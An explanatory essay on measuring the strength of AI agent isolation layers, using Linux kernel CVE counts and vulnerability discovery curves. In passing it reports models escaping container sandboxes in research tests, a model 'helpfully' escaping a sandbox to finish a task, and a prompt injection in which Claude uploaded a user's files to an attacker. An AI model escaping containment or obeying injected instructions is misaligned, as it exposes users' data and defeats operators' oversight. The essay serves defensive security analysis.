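# Can the strength of an AI containment boundary be measured?

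## What it would mean to measure an isolation layer

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, often including a command line on which it can run code. Nobody can read all of that code before it runs, so operators put the agent inside an isolation layer, which is software or hardware that separates the agent's code from the machine and network around it. The agent escapes when it reads, changes or reaches something outside the layer that the operator meant to keep from it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) reports that reviews of recent incidents show determined agents can escape from both containers and virtual machines.

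Anyone choosing an isolation layer would like a number for how hard it is to escape. Numbers exist for most other properties of these systems. When Amazon's engineers designed Firecracker, a layer that now runs untrusted code for many cloud customers, they set a 10% target for the memory and processor time it could waste. They had no such target for isolation, which *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) lists among the qualities that "remain stubbornly qualitative".

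### The layers and what they share with the host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, and programs ask it for access to them by making system calls. A program that exploits the right kind of bug in the kernel can take over the whole machine. Isolation layers differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's system calls.

In a container (Docker is the best-known tool for making them), the host's own kernel handles the agent's system calls. The agent's code runs as an ordinary process that has access only to its own files, its own list of processes and a limited share of memory, and a filter blocks some system calls. The filter can't block many without breaking ordinary software. Agache and colleagues point out that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. Any call the filter allows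 goes to the same kernel that runs everything else on the machine.

A userspace kernel is a substitute kernel that sits between the agent's code and the host kernel. The main example is gVisor, an open-source system from Google. Its central component, the Sentry, reimplements much of Linux as a normal program. If the agent's code requests its process number, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table without passing the request to the host. For other requests, such as reading a file on the host, the Sentry has to make its own call to the host kernel, from a short permitted list. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code.

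A full virtual machine gives the agent its own complete kernel, running on simulated hardware. The host treats that inner kernel as untrusted. The virtual machine and the host still share the processor, the program that simulates the hardware (the virtual machine monitor), and the part of the host kernel that supports the monitor. QEMU, a widely used monitor, has over 1.4 million lines of code and can simulate more than 40 devices. A microVM uses the same arrangement with a smaller monitor. Firecracker, for example, has about 50,000 lines and offers little more than a network card, a disk and a serial port. It still relies on KVM, the virtualization code inside the Linux kernel, which adds another 120,000 lines.

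These layers can only partly be ranked from weak to strong. *SideKernel*, a 2026 paper on a microVM for coding agents, treats containers as weaker than microVMs, but says other comparisons depend on the threat and on how well each layer is built. gVisor's *Security Model* makes a similar point about virtual machines: code that simulates a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and mistakes in it are just as dangerous. gVisor's developers have an interest in making that argument, though nothing in it is wrong. None of these layers alone addresses side channels, where code infers secrets from the behavior of a processor it shares with others.

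All of them are used for agents. E2B and Vercel Sandbox, which rent out sandboxes for agents, run on Firecracker. The AI company Anthropic uses gVisor to run the code that its model Claude writes in the chat product, and built its desktop product Cowork around a full virtual machine. Much open-source agent software uses plain Docker.

The layer is also only part of the boundary. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, classifies isolation along separate axes for the tools an agent may use, the host machine and the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack that succeeded even though the virtual machine worked as designed. A malicious file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed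 the upload because the product has to connect to Anthropic to work. Even an accurate perfect score for the virtual machine would not have shown that the user's files were safe.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities, exploits and escapes

Much confusion about numbers comes from counting one thing and talking about another. A flaw is any mistake in code or configuration. Most flaws are harmless to security. A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could use to break a rule the system is supposed to enforce. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and an escape occurs when an agent gets out.

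Each step can fail. An agent may be unable to send input to the faulty code at all. If it can, other defenses may still stop the attack. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a comparison of five sandbox products, stresses that a reachable part of the kernel is not necessarily exploitable. An attacker who compromises one component, such as the Sentry, may still face another, such as the host kernel. An escape can also happen without a programming error. An operator can make one possible by giving a container too many privileges, and the Cowork files left through a permitted address.

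### Four candidate quantities

"How strong is this layer?" could be a question about at least four different things.

One is the number of flaws present. Nobody can observe it directly. People count the vulnerabilities that somebody has found and published, which leaves out those still undiscovered and may include many that the maintainers have since fixed. Another is the time until the next discovery, which depends on the software and also on how many people are looking. A third is cost: how much money, time or computation a given attacker must spend to get out with a stated probability. This is the closest to what "strength" means for a lock or a safe, and it is what escape resistance means here. The last is the probability *p* that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the probability of at least one escape in *n* attempts is

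1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Independence is a strong assumption. Anthropic reports that prompt injection attacks, in which hostile text hijacks an agent, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. A "99.9% safe" rating for one attempt is therefore a poor guide to safety over a hundred. At 0.1% per attempt, the formula gives 9.5% for 100 attempts, which is higher than the reported figure. Rounding could explain the gap, since a true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%. Attempts could also tend to fail together because they meet the same obstacle.

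These quantities can rank two layers differently. In an invented example, layer A has 40 flaws, and a $100 attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding through any given flaw. Layer B has a single flaw, which the same attempt has a one in ten chance of exploiting. Outside researchers make 1,000 such attempts a month on layer A, which is popular, and one a month on layer B, which hardly anyone has heard of.

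| | Layer A | Layer B | Which looks stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws present | 40 | 1 | B |
| Average wait until the next discovery | 2.5 months | 10 months | B |
| Average spending until the first escape | $250,000 | $1,000 | A |
| Probability of escape per attempt | 0.04% | 10% | A |

A buyer who compares the number of flaws, or how often new ones are reported, will choose layer B, which an attacker can open for $1,000. New flaws in B are reported rarely because few people are interested in it. If B's maintainers repair its one flaw, B becomes the stronger layer on every row, while repairing one flaw in A changes almost nothing. A figure for either layer therefore applies only to a particular version with particular fixes installed.

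The ranking of real products also depends on what is measured. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five with default settings on one machine. gVisor let the agent's code reach the fewest of 14 risky kernel features (5), but came fourth on how many pieces of information about the host leaked inside (2). Arrakis, a microVM product, left the most features reachable (12), more than even the plain container, but leaked only one piece of host information where the container leaked ten. microsandbox runs on an engine with no published vulnerabilities, but that engine also had no upstream automated testing program and no academic study, so they left it unranked on that measure rather than treat the zero as a good mark. They declined to combine the results into an overall ranking.

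### When a measure is valid

Different people can easily reproduce all of these counts, but that does not show whether the counts bear on escape. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) uses "construct" for the abstract property of interest and "metric" for the computation meant to indicate it, and notes that a metric cannot itself establish whether it is a sound indicator.

Tempero and Ralph (2026), in *Making Software Metrics Useful*, start from the purpose of measuring, which is to compare things that are awkward to compare directly. A valid measure must put two objects in the same order as a direct comparison would, a requirement engineers call the representation condition. Tempero and Ralph illustrate its failure with a gardener who notices that rocky gardens are harder to manage and so grades gardens by counting rocks. The count is accurate, but it is easy to find a good garden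 with many rocks.

The most direct way to compare two isolation layers would be to set the same attacker on each, with the same budget, and see which fails. Researchers have seldom done this. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that their isolation designs are almost never tested against one another on a shared benchmark. Without such tests, there is little evidence to show whether a convenient substitute, such as lines of code, is a good measure of strength.

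Tempero and Ralph's remedy is to combine several metrics instead of looking for the single best one, using statistical methods that estimate the common factor behind them. This requires the metrics to correlate, and the results for the five sandboxes do not look promising in that respect. Five products would also be too few to estimate much. For now, it seems wiser not to add up the columns, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose.

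A measure also has to predict, because buyers care about next year's attacks and a formula that fits past discoveries may not predict future ones. In the talk *Mostly sunny with a chance of cyber*, Flater (2016), a researcher at the US standards agency NIST, compares the problem with weather forecasting. A forecaster can miss small details on the radar and still see a hurricane coming, but in software the overlooked detail is often the emergency. Past attempts have a poor record. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), a survey of work published between 1981 and 2008, found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". In *Bad security metrics*, Flater (2018) still took it as generally acknowledged that few metrics predict as well as their uses require.

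Finally, a measure that people use as a number has to do more than rank things. NIST gives the example of an uncalibrated thermometer, which shows which of two rooms is warmer but not by how much, until someone does the experiments that tie its readings to degrees. Counts of vulnerabilities look like real numbers, but a product with two known vulnerabilities is not twice as vulnerable as a product with one. Flater goes further, calling vulnerability a quality and saying it is mostly nonsense to claim that one program has five times as much of it as another. That seems right for counts but too strong for the cost of escape, because dollars have a zero and a unit. "Five times as expensive for this attacker to escape" has a clear meaning, though it is hard to find out whether it is true.

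### How agents differ from human attackers

Most of the available data on vulnerabilities comes from people attacking software from outside. These attackers must first find a way to run code on the target machine, and many defenses work by preventing that. An agent, by contrast, can already run code inside its container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability as "granted by design". An agent also doesn't need a hostile purpose to escape. Anthropic says its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish an assigned task.

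Agents' attempts can also be cheap. Marchand and colleagues planted known weaknesses in containers for models to find, and many of the runs cost around $1. If each attempt on the invented layer A cost $1 instead of $100, with the same chance of success, the average cost of an escape would fall from $250,000 to $2,500, even though the layer had not changed. Success in the experiments also rose with the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) that a model could use on a run, so Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of successes at one budget does not rule out a vulnerability.

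The attacker also changes quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 56% of cases. Claude Mythos Preview, announced the following April, succeeded at least once in every case. The comparison favors the newer model, which had 40 times as many tokens to spend and needed only one success per case. Still, a layer tested against the best model available in autumn may face a much more capable one by spring, and the old result won't show that it is out of date.

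Measurement can still be useful, but a metric simplifies a complex system, which necessarily requires assumptions, as Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans observe in *Measuring Security*. These may concern the attacker, the budget, the version of the software or the number of people searching it for faults, and they seldom appear next to the figure. To interpret any number given for a boundary's strength, a reader therefore needs to know what it estimates and under which assumptions.

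## Counting published vulnerabilities: the Linux kernel

The easiest number to get for a container boundary is the count of published vulnerabilities in the kernel underneath it. For most containers this is the Linux kernel, whose known vulnerabilities are listed in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, a public list that gives each one its own number. By 30 November, the kernel project had assigned 9,787 CVEs for 2026, compared with 2,667 for 2025, according to figures from the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman in Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026). If CVE counts measured weakness, Linux would have become nearly four times as weak in a year.

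### How a flaw gets a number

A CVE usually begins when somebody finds a flaw. The finder may be an outside researcher, a company's own security team or a developer trying to fix a crash. An organization authorized by the CVE program, called a CVE Numbering Authority, then assigns the flaw a number, as OpenSSF's *Linux Kernel Achieves CVE Numbering Authority Status* (2024) explains. Many software makers are the authority for their own products. The authority publishes a short record of the flaw, and NIST adds it to its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST's analysts used to attach a severity score and a list of affected products to every entry.

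The kernel project, by contrast, identifies vulnerabilities by starting from their fixes. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a CVE team reviews the bug fixes that go into stable releases and assigns a CVE number to any that might matter for security. The team does not automatically assign numbers to unfixed problems. If it misses a fix, a user can write to the team to request a number.

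A kernel CVE therefore records a repair. If an operator has installed every fix that has a CVE number, and the fixes work, an agent can't use any of the counted flaws. It would need an uncounted flaw that nobody has found, that somebody has found and kept secret, or that the maintainers know about but haven't yet repaired.

### The change of February 2024

Until early 2024, other organizations decided which kernel bugs received CVEs. ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Kernel Project Becomes CVE Numbering Authority* reports that Kroah-Hartman complained of "haphazard assignments" by outsiders. On 13 February 2024, the kernel project became the authority that assigns its own CVEs. The statistics site Command Linux counts about 300 kernel CVEs in 2023 and 3,529 in 2024. The change in who assigns CVEs is a more plausible explanation for this roughly twelvefold rise than a decline in the quality of the code.

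The project's own figures show this more clearly because they sort CVEs by the year developers fixed the bug. The rows up to 2024 come from a post Kroah-Hartman wrote as gregkh when the kernel reached its 10,000th CVE. The last two rows come from his November 2026 table, which appears to sort CVEs the same way.

| Year of the fix | CVEs assigned |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 |
| 2020 | 17 |
| 2021 | 732 |
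| 2022 | 2,041 |
| 2023 | 1,464 |
| 2024 | 3,069 |
| 2025 | 2,667 |
| 2026 (to 30 November) | 9,787 |

The kernel had no numbering authority of its own from 2021 to 2023, and the rows for those years are large because the team later went back and numbered old fixes. There are therefore two figures for the same kernel in 2023, about 300 and 1,464. The lower figure is rough and comes from Command Linux, which is not a strong source, but the gap would remain even if that figure were off by a factor of two. The rows for 2019 and 2020 are nearly empty because the team has hardly gone back that far, not because Linux had almost no vulnerabilities then.

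The maintainers say they number so many fixes because the kernel sits underneath everything else on a machine, so almost any bug in it might be exploitable. When they fix a bug, it is often unclear whether an attacker could use it. They therefore describe themselves as "overly cautious". The policy worried people who run vulnerability databases. In *The Linux CNA*, Jericho (2024), the pen name of the vulnerability researcher Brian Martin, sided with several well-known critics of the decision. Some people feared that the project meant to flood the catalogue until everyone gave up on it. An article on the kernel news site LWN rejects this. According to the article, readers take one line of the documentation, about numbering "any bugfix" the team identifies, too literally, and the team numbers only flaws that pose a possible risk to security. David Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation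 but not on kernel CVEs, wrote on a security mailing list that the team numbers doubtful cases but not typing errors in comments.

That policy is defensible for people who have to decide what to install, but it ruins comparisons between products. The kernel went from issuing no CVEs to third place among issuers in 2024 and first in 2025, as Kroah-Hartman recounts in a post excerpted in LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*. In the first half of 2026, Linux had 2,308 CVEs and Microsoft had 843. Kroah-Hartman argued that the lead reflects responsible reporting, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but other projects do count differently. The browser Firefox had 255 CVEs in the same period, one of which covers 155 separate vulnerabilities and another 110, according to OpenNET (2026). Giving each of those vulnerabilities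 its own CVE would raise Firefox's count from 255 to 518 with no change to its code.

### Why the count rose again in 2026

The 2024 rule can't explain the rise in 2026, because it was already in force. This time, people were looking harder and with different tools. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle reports to the kernel's security list, wrote that the list was receiving five to ten reports a day by spring 2026, up from two or three a week about two years earlier (quoted in Willison 2026). He said that AI tools had also produced much of the earlier increase, but those reports were mostly worthless, whereas now most were correct.

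The number of CVE fixes per kernel release shows the same break. It averaged around 500 from version 6.9 to 6.19. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* puts it at roughly 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2. When a reader asked Kroah-Hartman whether these were new vulnerabilities or repaired ones, he answered "Fixed", according to the Russian news item *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). Some of the records include credits for AI-assisted analysis, but Kroah-Hartman's totals aren't broken down by how people found each bug, so nobody can say what share of the 9,787 were found with AI.

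Brad Spengler, a longtime critic of the project's handling of security, counted 892 kernel CVEs in May 2026 with a few days of the month left. Spengler (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs hit a record pace in May*, points out that the three months with higher totals, in 2024 and 2025, all included old fixes that the team was numbering late. The May 2026 count included no such backlog. Peaks of about the same height can therefore have unrelated causes, such as late numbering or a real increase in discovery.

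Finding more flaws could make the kernel stronger or weaker. Each repair removes a flaw, so a machine that installs the fixes should be more secure. But attackers have the same tools. According to Kroah-Hartman, as reported by Rupture Brief Tech, the average time from a flaw's discovery to a working exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to seven in 2026. The effort needed to escape could have fallen over the year even as the number of flaws fell, and a CVE count does not separate the two effects.

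Forecasters underestimated the rise. In June 2026 FIRST, an association of security response teams, raised its forecast for the year to about 66,000 CVEs across all software because disclosures were running over 45% above its earlier projections, according to noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* (2026). The year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026).

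### Biases that better arithmetic won't remove

These problems are old. Steve Christey, then editor of the CVE list at MITRE, and Brian Martin, then at a rival database, gave a talk at the 2013 Black Hat security conference on how researchers and journalists misuse vulnerability statistics. They also wrote an accompanying white paper, *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013). Christey told eWeek that the most common error is to present figures without accounting for bias in the original data, often because the analyst is using a database that someone else runs.

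Attention is the most obvious source of bias. People find flaws where they look, and they look at software that is popular, new or easy to test. Martin wrote in a blog post about the talk that one researcher can shift the statistics significantly (Jericho, 2013, *Buying Into the Bias*). More recently, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw had 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026, compared with 445 for all of Oracle's products and 284 for Apple's. OpenClaw may well be less secure than an iPhone, but the counts would look much the same if it had merely drawn more scrutiny. The engine behind microsandbox is the opposite case, because it has been little studied.

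The count also depends on what qualifies as a vulnerability. In 2026 Kroah-Hartman examined a claim that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 79 kernel vulnerabilities. According to Rupture Brief Tech, 14 of the reports weren't bugs, 15 described real bugs that developers had already fixed, and 24 had no detail beyond a crash. The other 26 were real bugs that still needed attention, but six were duplicates. Seven of the remaining 20 worked only if someone made the machine open a specially built disk image, and under a long-standing kernel rule such flaws aren't security issues. He ended up counting 10 fixes. The same batch of reports could therefore give a count of 79, 26, 20 or 10, depending on who is counting and what they think the kernel should resist. The disk-image rule makes sense for a laptop whose owner controls what gets plugged in, but it may not suit a machine that runs an agent's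 code if the agent is allowed to ask the host to open disk images.

Duplicates inflate raw counts of vulnerability reports. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication" as different people found the same bugs with the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The CVE system handles duplicates by giving each flaw one number, however many people found it. That is right for a catalogue, but it discards useful information about how much effort an attack takes. A flaw that five people found in the same week was evidently easy to find, yet the catalogue lists it the same way as one that took a specialist a year.

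Finally, some repairs never receive a number. A developer may fix a crash without realizing that an attacker could have used it. The kernel's developers try to reduce this problem by assigning numbers even when they are unsure, so many harmless bugs get numbered too. A project with stricter rules for assigning numbers will have a shorter list and probably more unnumbered repairs, and a buyer who compares the two lists will favor that project because its list is shorter.

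Counting only the serious vulnerabilities requires someone to judge which ones are serious, and raters disagree. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for kernel.org as of 06/15/2026* (2026) lists the kernel project's ratings alongside NIST's for the same flaws. For one flaw, the kernel project rated the effect on confidentiality and integrity as high, while NIST rated both as none.

Sultan Alsawaf, a kernel developer at the Linux vendor CIQ, tried a more thorough approach after the kernel project published 432 CVEs in two days in July 2026. Alsawaf (2026) had a series of Claude models examine all 481 kernel CVEs published since the start of that month. Cheaper models dismissed the easy cases from their descriptions, and more capable ones read the fixes and then tried to refute each remaining finding. The pool shrank from 481 to 267, then 63, then 27. In the end, the models judged that 472 didn't warrant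 urgent patching, nine were urgent only for particular setups, and none was an emergency for the industry at large. The exercise cost about $192, but it only addressed how urgently to install fixes. Some of the dismissals rest partly on the existence of a fix, which practically every kernel CVE has, but a fix doesn't protect an operator who hasn't installed it. The models also reasoned from source code and did not test their conclusions by attacking anything.

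### Whether the database predicts anything

Biased data can still be useful for prediction if the biases stay constant. In *An Empirical Study on Using the National Vulnerability Database*, Zhang, Caragea and Ou (2011) tested whether the NVD's records could predict the time until the next vulnerability in a given program, which is one thing a buyer might mean by strength. They built a range of inputs from the records and tried several machine-learning methods, but the data generally predicted poorly, except for a few vendors and programs.

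A negative result like this doesn't prove that no method could work, and algorithms have improved since 2011. But the records themselves are part of the problem. Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues (2020), in *Cleaning the NVD*, checked the database systematically and found inconsistent or missing publication dates, vendor and product names, severity scores and types of flaw. Wrong dates are particularly damaging to predictions of when the next vulnerability will be discovered, and they also affect the curves that researchers fit to CVE dates.

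The database has since become less uniform. In April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer analyze every CVE. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. It now adds details only to entries that meet its priority criteria, such as flaws in critical software. The others stay in the database, labeled "Lowest Priority". NIST has also stopped routinely scoring the severity of flaws that the submitter has already scored, so disagreements like the one over the kernel flaw will be harder to spot.

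These decisions are reasonable for an overloaded agency, but they introduce another break in the data series. NIST tried to complete the records from 2015 to 2023 for all software alike. A model trained on those records would now have to predict from records whose completeness depends on how important NIST considers the product. The kernel's own break falls in 2024, so it is hard to find a stretch of recent years that could be treated as having constant rules.

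### Sorting flaws by cause

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, examined all 115 Linux CVEs with a critical severity score as of late 2017 and assessed whether a different operating system design would have prevented each one. Their study makes the best use of CVEs as evidence about isolation, and it hardly depends on how many CVEs there are.

In Linux, drivers, file systems and network code all run inside the kernel with full privileges. A microkernel keeps only a small core at that level and runs everything else as separate programs with limited access. The paper's example was seL4, a microkernel from Heiser's own research group with about 9,000 lines of code, against 26 million for Linux. It is small enough that researchers have formally verified it, meaning they have proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires.

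Biggs and colleagues imagined a security-critical application that needs a network connection, storage and a display. They worked out what each flaw could still do to it, in the worst case, if Linux's functions ran on top of a microkernel. Two of them classified every CVE independently, and the third settled disagreements. For example, a bug in a wireless driver would affect only that driver, because the driver would no longer share memory with the kernel. A bug in memory page management could also occur in a microkernel, which still has to do that job, but verification would have excluded it. Three CVEs had too little information to classify, which left 112.

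| With a microkernel design, the flaw would be | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated if the kernel is also formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Limited to knocking out one service | 19 | 17% |
| Limited, but still able to expose or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

A verified microkernel would thus have eliminated 40% of the critical flaws, and 96% would no longer have been critical.

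This is sounder than counting because if twice as many people had searched Linux and found the same mixture of flaws, the count would have doubled but the percentages would have stayed the same. The conclusion also rests on a mechanism that others can check. A driver that runs outside the kernel can't overwrite the kernel's memory, regardless of who finds the bug or how CVE numbers are assigned. Biggs and colleagues also published their verdict on each CVE, so critics can dispute individual verdicts. The same approach applies to an agent's sandbox, where the question is whether the code inside could reach the faulty part of the kernel.

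The mixture of flaws can still be biased. Of the 115 CVEs, 74 have numbers from 2016 or 2017, although the list goes back to 1999. Twelve have nearly consecutive numbers and the same verdict, in the fourth row of the table, so they look like a single batch of similar reports. Without them, a verified microkernel would eliminate 45% of the flaws instead of 40%. That difference is within the margin of about nine percentage points that Biggs and colleagues allow for, but it shows how much a burst of attention to one component can change the result.

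The comparison is also one-sided. It estimates how many of Linux's flaws would survive in an imaginary system with all of Linux's functions, but it leaves out any new flaws that system would have, because nobody has built it. In *seL4*, Heiser has since acknowledged that a microkernel does not remove the danger by itself, and uses critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernel-based systems to argue for verification. The percentages also don't measure resistance to escape. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so eliminating 40% of them could make escape much harder or no harder, depending on whether the flaw that is easiest to exploit is among the 40%.

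### What the counts are good for

CVEs were meant to let people refer to the same flaw and check whether they have fixed it, and they work well for this. An operator who runs agents in containers can compare the host's kernel version with the published records to see which fixes are missing. Kroah-Hartman considers failure to update a bigger problem than the speed at which exploits now appear, and operators can at least act on a list of missing fixes.

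SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that after the 432 CVEs in July, Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the network company Akamai, argued that reviewing and patching each flaw individually was becoming impractical. One alternative he suggested was to update every machine once a week, though large organizations with slow testing procedures would struggle to do this. Regular updates also include fixes that have no CVE. In one 2026 test of a virtual machine, such a fix turned out to matter, and an operator who installed only fixes with CVEs would have missed it.

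## Fitting curves to discovery dates: the Alhazmi-Malaiya model

A count of published vulnerabilities omits the ones nobody has found yet. Vulnerability discovery models are an attempt to estimate how many of those there are from the dates of past discoveries. An analyst plots the running total of known vulnerabilities against time, fits a curve to the points and extends it. If the curve levels off at 100 and people have found 90 so far, about 10 should remain.

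The idea comes from software reliability engineering. Before a release, testers run a program, record each failure and fix its cause. As fewer bugs remain, the running total of failures rises more slowly. The level at which the total would flatten is an estimate of how many bugs the program originally had, and managers use such estimates to decide how much more testing to pay for.

Vulnerabilities are a kind of bug, so researchers tried the same curves on them. In *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (2005), Alhazmi and Malaiya compared five models, including their own logistic model, which later work usually takes as its starting point. They knew the analogy was imperfect. Testing inside a company is a fairly well-defined process, but outsiders find many vulnerabilities over a product's whole life, and how hard they look depends on how popular it is. Vulnerabilities are also rare,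 so a security curve has far fewer data points to fit. Malaiya's lecture slides, *Vulnerability Discovery Models*, list about 10,000 known defects in Windows 98 but only 84 known vulnerabilities.

### Deriving the logistic curve

Let y be the number of vulnerabilities that people have found t months after release. Alhazmi and Malaiya assume that new discoveries come at the rate

dy/dt = Ay(B − y).

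B is the total number of flaws that people will eventually find, so B − y is the number still to be found, and the discovery rate falls as B − y shrinks. The factor y, the number found so far, is a proxy for attention, which grows as a product gains users and more people look for its flaws. The constant A scales the rate.

To solve the equation, put everything that contains y on one side:

dy / (y(B − y)) = A dt.

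The fraction on the left splits into simpler ones, because 1/(y(B − y)) equals (1/B) × (1/y + 1/(B − y)). Integrating both sides and multiplying by B gives

ln(y / (B − y)) = ABt + constant.

Taking exponentials turns this into y/(B − y) = e^(ABt)/(BC), where 1/(BC) is just a convenient way to write the constant. Solving for y gives the Alhazmi-Malaiya logistic model:

y = B / (BCe^(−ABt) + 1).

As t grows, the exponential term vanishes and y approaches B. C sets the starting value, which is B/(BC + 1), or roughly 1/C when BC is large. The curve can't start at exactly zero, because the discovery rate would then stay at zero. The discovery rate peaks at AB²/4 a month, when y reaches B/2.

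The S shape matches three phases that Alhazmi and Malaiya saw in operating-system data. Few people use a new system, so vulnerabilities are found slowly at first. As the system gains users, the total found climbs at a nearly steady rate. Then a newer version draws users and researchers away, and the total levels off.

Alhazmi and Malaiya attribute this levelling to both declining attention and a shrinking pool of remaining flaws. The curve doesn't show how much each contributes. B is therefore the number of vulnerabilities that people will find given the attention the product gets, which may be far below the number it contains. An isolation layer that researchers abandoned after a year would have a low, flat curve regardless of its strength.

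### The other models

The alternatives differ mainly in what they assume about the discovery rate. The letters in these formulas mean different things from row to row.

| Model | Discoveries by time t | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson's thermodynamic model | (k/γ) ln(Ct) | The discovery rate falls in proportion to 1/t |
| Rescorla's linear model, also called quadratic | Bt²/2 + Kt | The rate itself rises or falls along a straight line |
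| Rescorla's exponential model | N(1 − e^(−λt)) | The rate is proportional to the number left |
| Straight line | At + B | The rate is constant |
| Alhazmi and Malaiya's effort-based model | B(1 − e^(−λE)) | As in the exponential model, but usage E replaces time |

In the effort-based model, E is the number of internet users each month multiplied by the product's market share, summed over the months. This is an attempt to account for the effort spent searching for flaws, but it also counts users who aren't searching for any. Alhazmi and Malaiya report that the model fits very well but that the data it needs can be very hard to collect. For Windows NT 4.0, Malaiya's slides give an eventual total of 108 vulnerabilities with the effort-based model and 136 with the logistic one. They also list 162 vulnerabilities found by some later date.

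### Close fits with different totals

An example shows why the totals are so unreliable. Suppose one product follows the logistic curve with A = 0.001, B = 100 and C = 0.5, and another with A = 0.0005, B = 200 and C = 0.505.

| Months since release | Found, if the eventual total is 100 | Found, if the eventual total is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 24 | 18.1 | 19.7 |
| 36 | 42.3 | 53.2 |
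| 60 | 89.0 | 160.0 |
| 120 | 100.0 | 199.9 |

After a year the curves differ by less than a fifth of a vulnerability, although one product has about 94 left to find and the other 194. Real discoveries come at irregular intervals. Even if they arrive independently, a count that averages six will typically be off by two or three, far more than the difference between the curves. At 24 months the gap is still smaller than the normal scatter. The data begin to distinguish the two totals only in about the third year, when the lower curve starts to bend. An analyst can estimate the total once discoveries have slowed, by which time many users will have moved to another version.

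Real fits have the same problem. Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted the five models to data from Windows 95, Windows XP and Red Hat Linux 6.2, and checked each fit with a chi-square test, which adds up the squared gaps between curve and data. They rejected a model if its p-value, the probability of a fit at least this bad if the model is correct, was below 0.05. The logistic model passed on all three systems and was the only one to pass on Windows 95, where discoveries had already levelled off. On Windows XP, which was then about three and a half years old, the logistic model passed with a p-value of 0.918 and predicted an eventual total of 107.5 vulnerabilities. Rescorla's exponential model also passed on Windows XP, with a p-value of 0.955 and a predicted total of about 5,629.

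Both models fit the same 88 discoveries, but one predicts about 20 more vulnerabilities and the other predicts over 5,500. The exponential model's total was also almost the same for the other two systems, at 5,629.7. Three different operating systems are unlikely to have totals within one vulnerability of each other. The number probably came from the fitting software's starting value, because almost any large total gives the same nearly straight line.

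The p-values also overstate how well the models fit. The test assumes that the data points vary independently, but each point in a running total includes all the earlier ones. For Windows 98, Malaiya's slides give a p-value so near 1 that, if the test suited the data, chance would produce a fit that close only about once in 13 billion tries. The fitted total was 37.7 vulnerabilities, but the same slides list 84 known ones, though they don't explain how either count was made. Malaiya attributes some of the growth to code that Windows 98 shared with later versions, because people who studied those versions could also find flaws in Windows 98.

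### The independent test on browsers

For years, only the people who had proposed these models tested them. In *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Nguyen and Massacci (2013) independently tested eight models on data up to mid-2012 from 30 major browser releases (12 of Chrome, eight of Firefox, and five each of Internet Explorer and Safari).

Nguyen and Massacci used up to five definitions of a vulnerability for each release, because sources count flaws differently. One flaw in Firefox 13, for example, has a single entry in Mozilla's security advisories but three in Mozilla's bug tracker and three in the NVD. These definitions gave them 96 data sets. They also analyzed each release separately, whereas earlier studies had often treated a browser as one program throughout its life. In previous work, they had found that a Firefox version could differ from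 its predecessor in 30% or more of its code.

Earlier studies had usually fitted each model once, to all the data available at the time. Nguyen and Massacci fitted each model to the first six months of a release, then to the first seven, and so on, for 32,504 curves in all. They gave a curve one point for a p-value of at least 0.8, no points for one below 0.05, and half a point for anything in between. They rejected a model if its average was below one half. This is lenient, since a model whose fits were always inconclusive would average exactly one half and pass. In one worked example, the logistic model fitted well in 1,526 of 3,895 cases, and the result was inconclusive in another 1,463.

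Anderson's model and Rescorla's quadratic model failed. The others were acceptable in a release's first 12 months, but only the S-shaped models, including the logistic one, remained acceptable until month 36. The S-shaped models had also fallen below the pass mark by about month 48.

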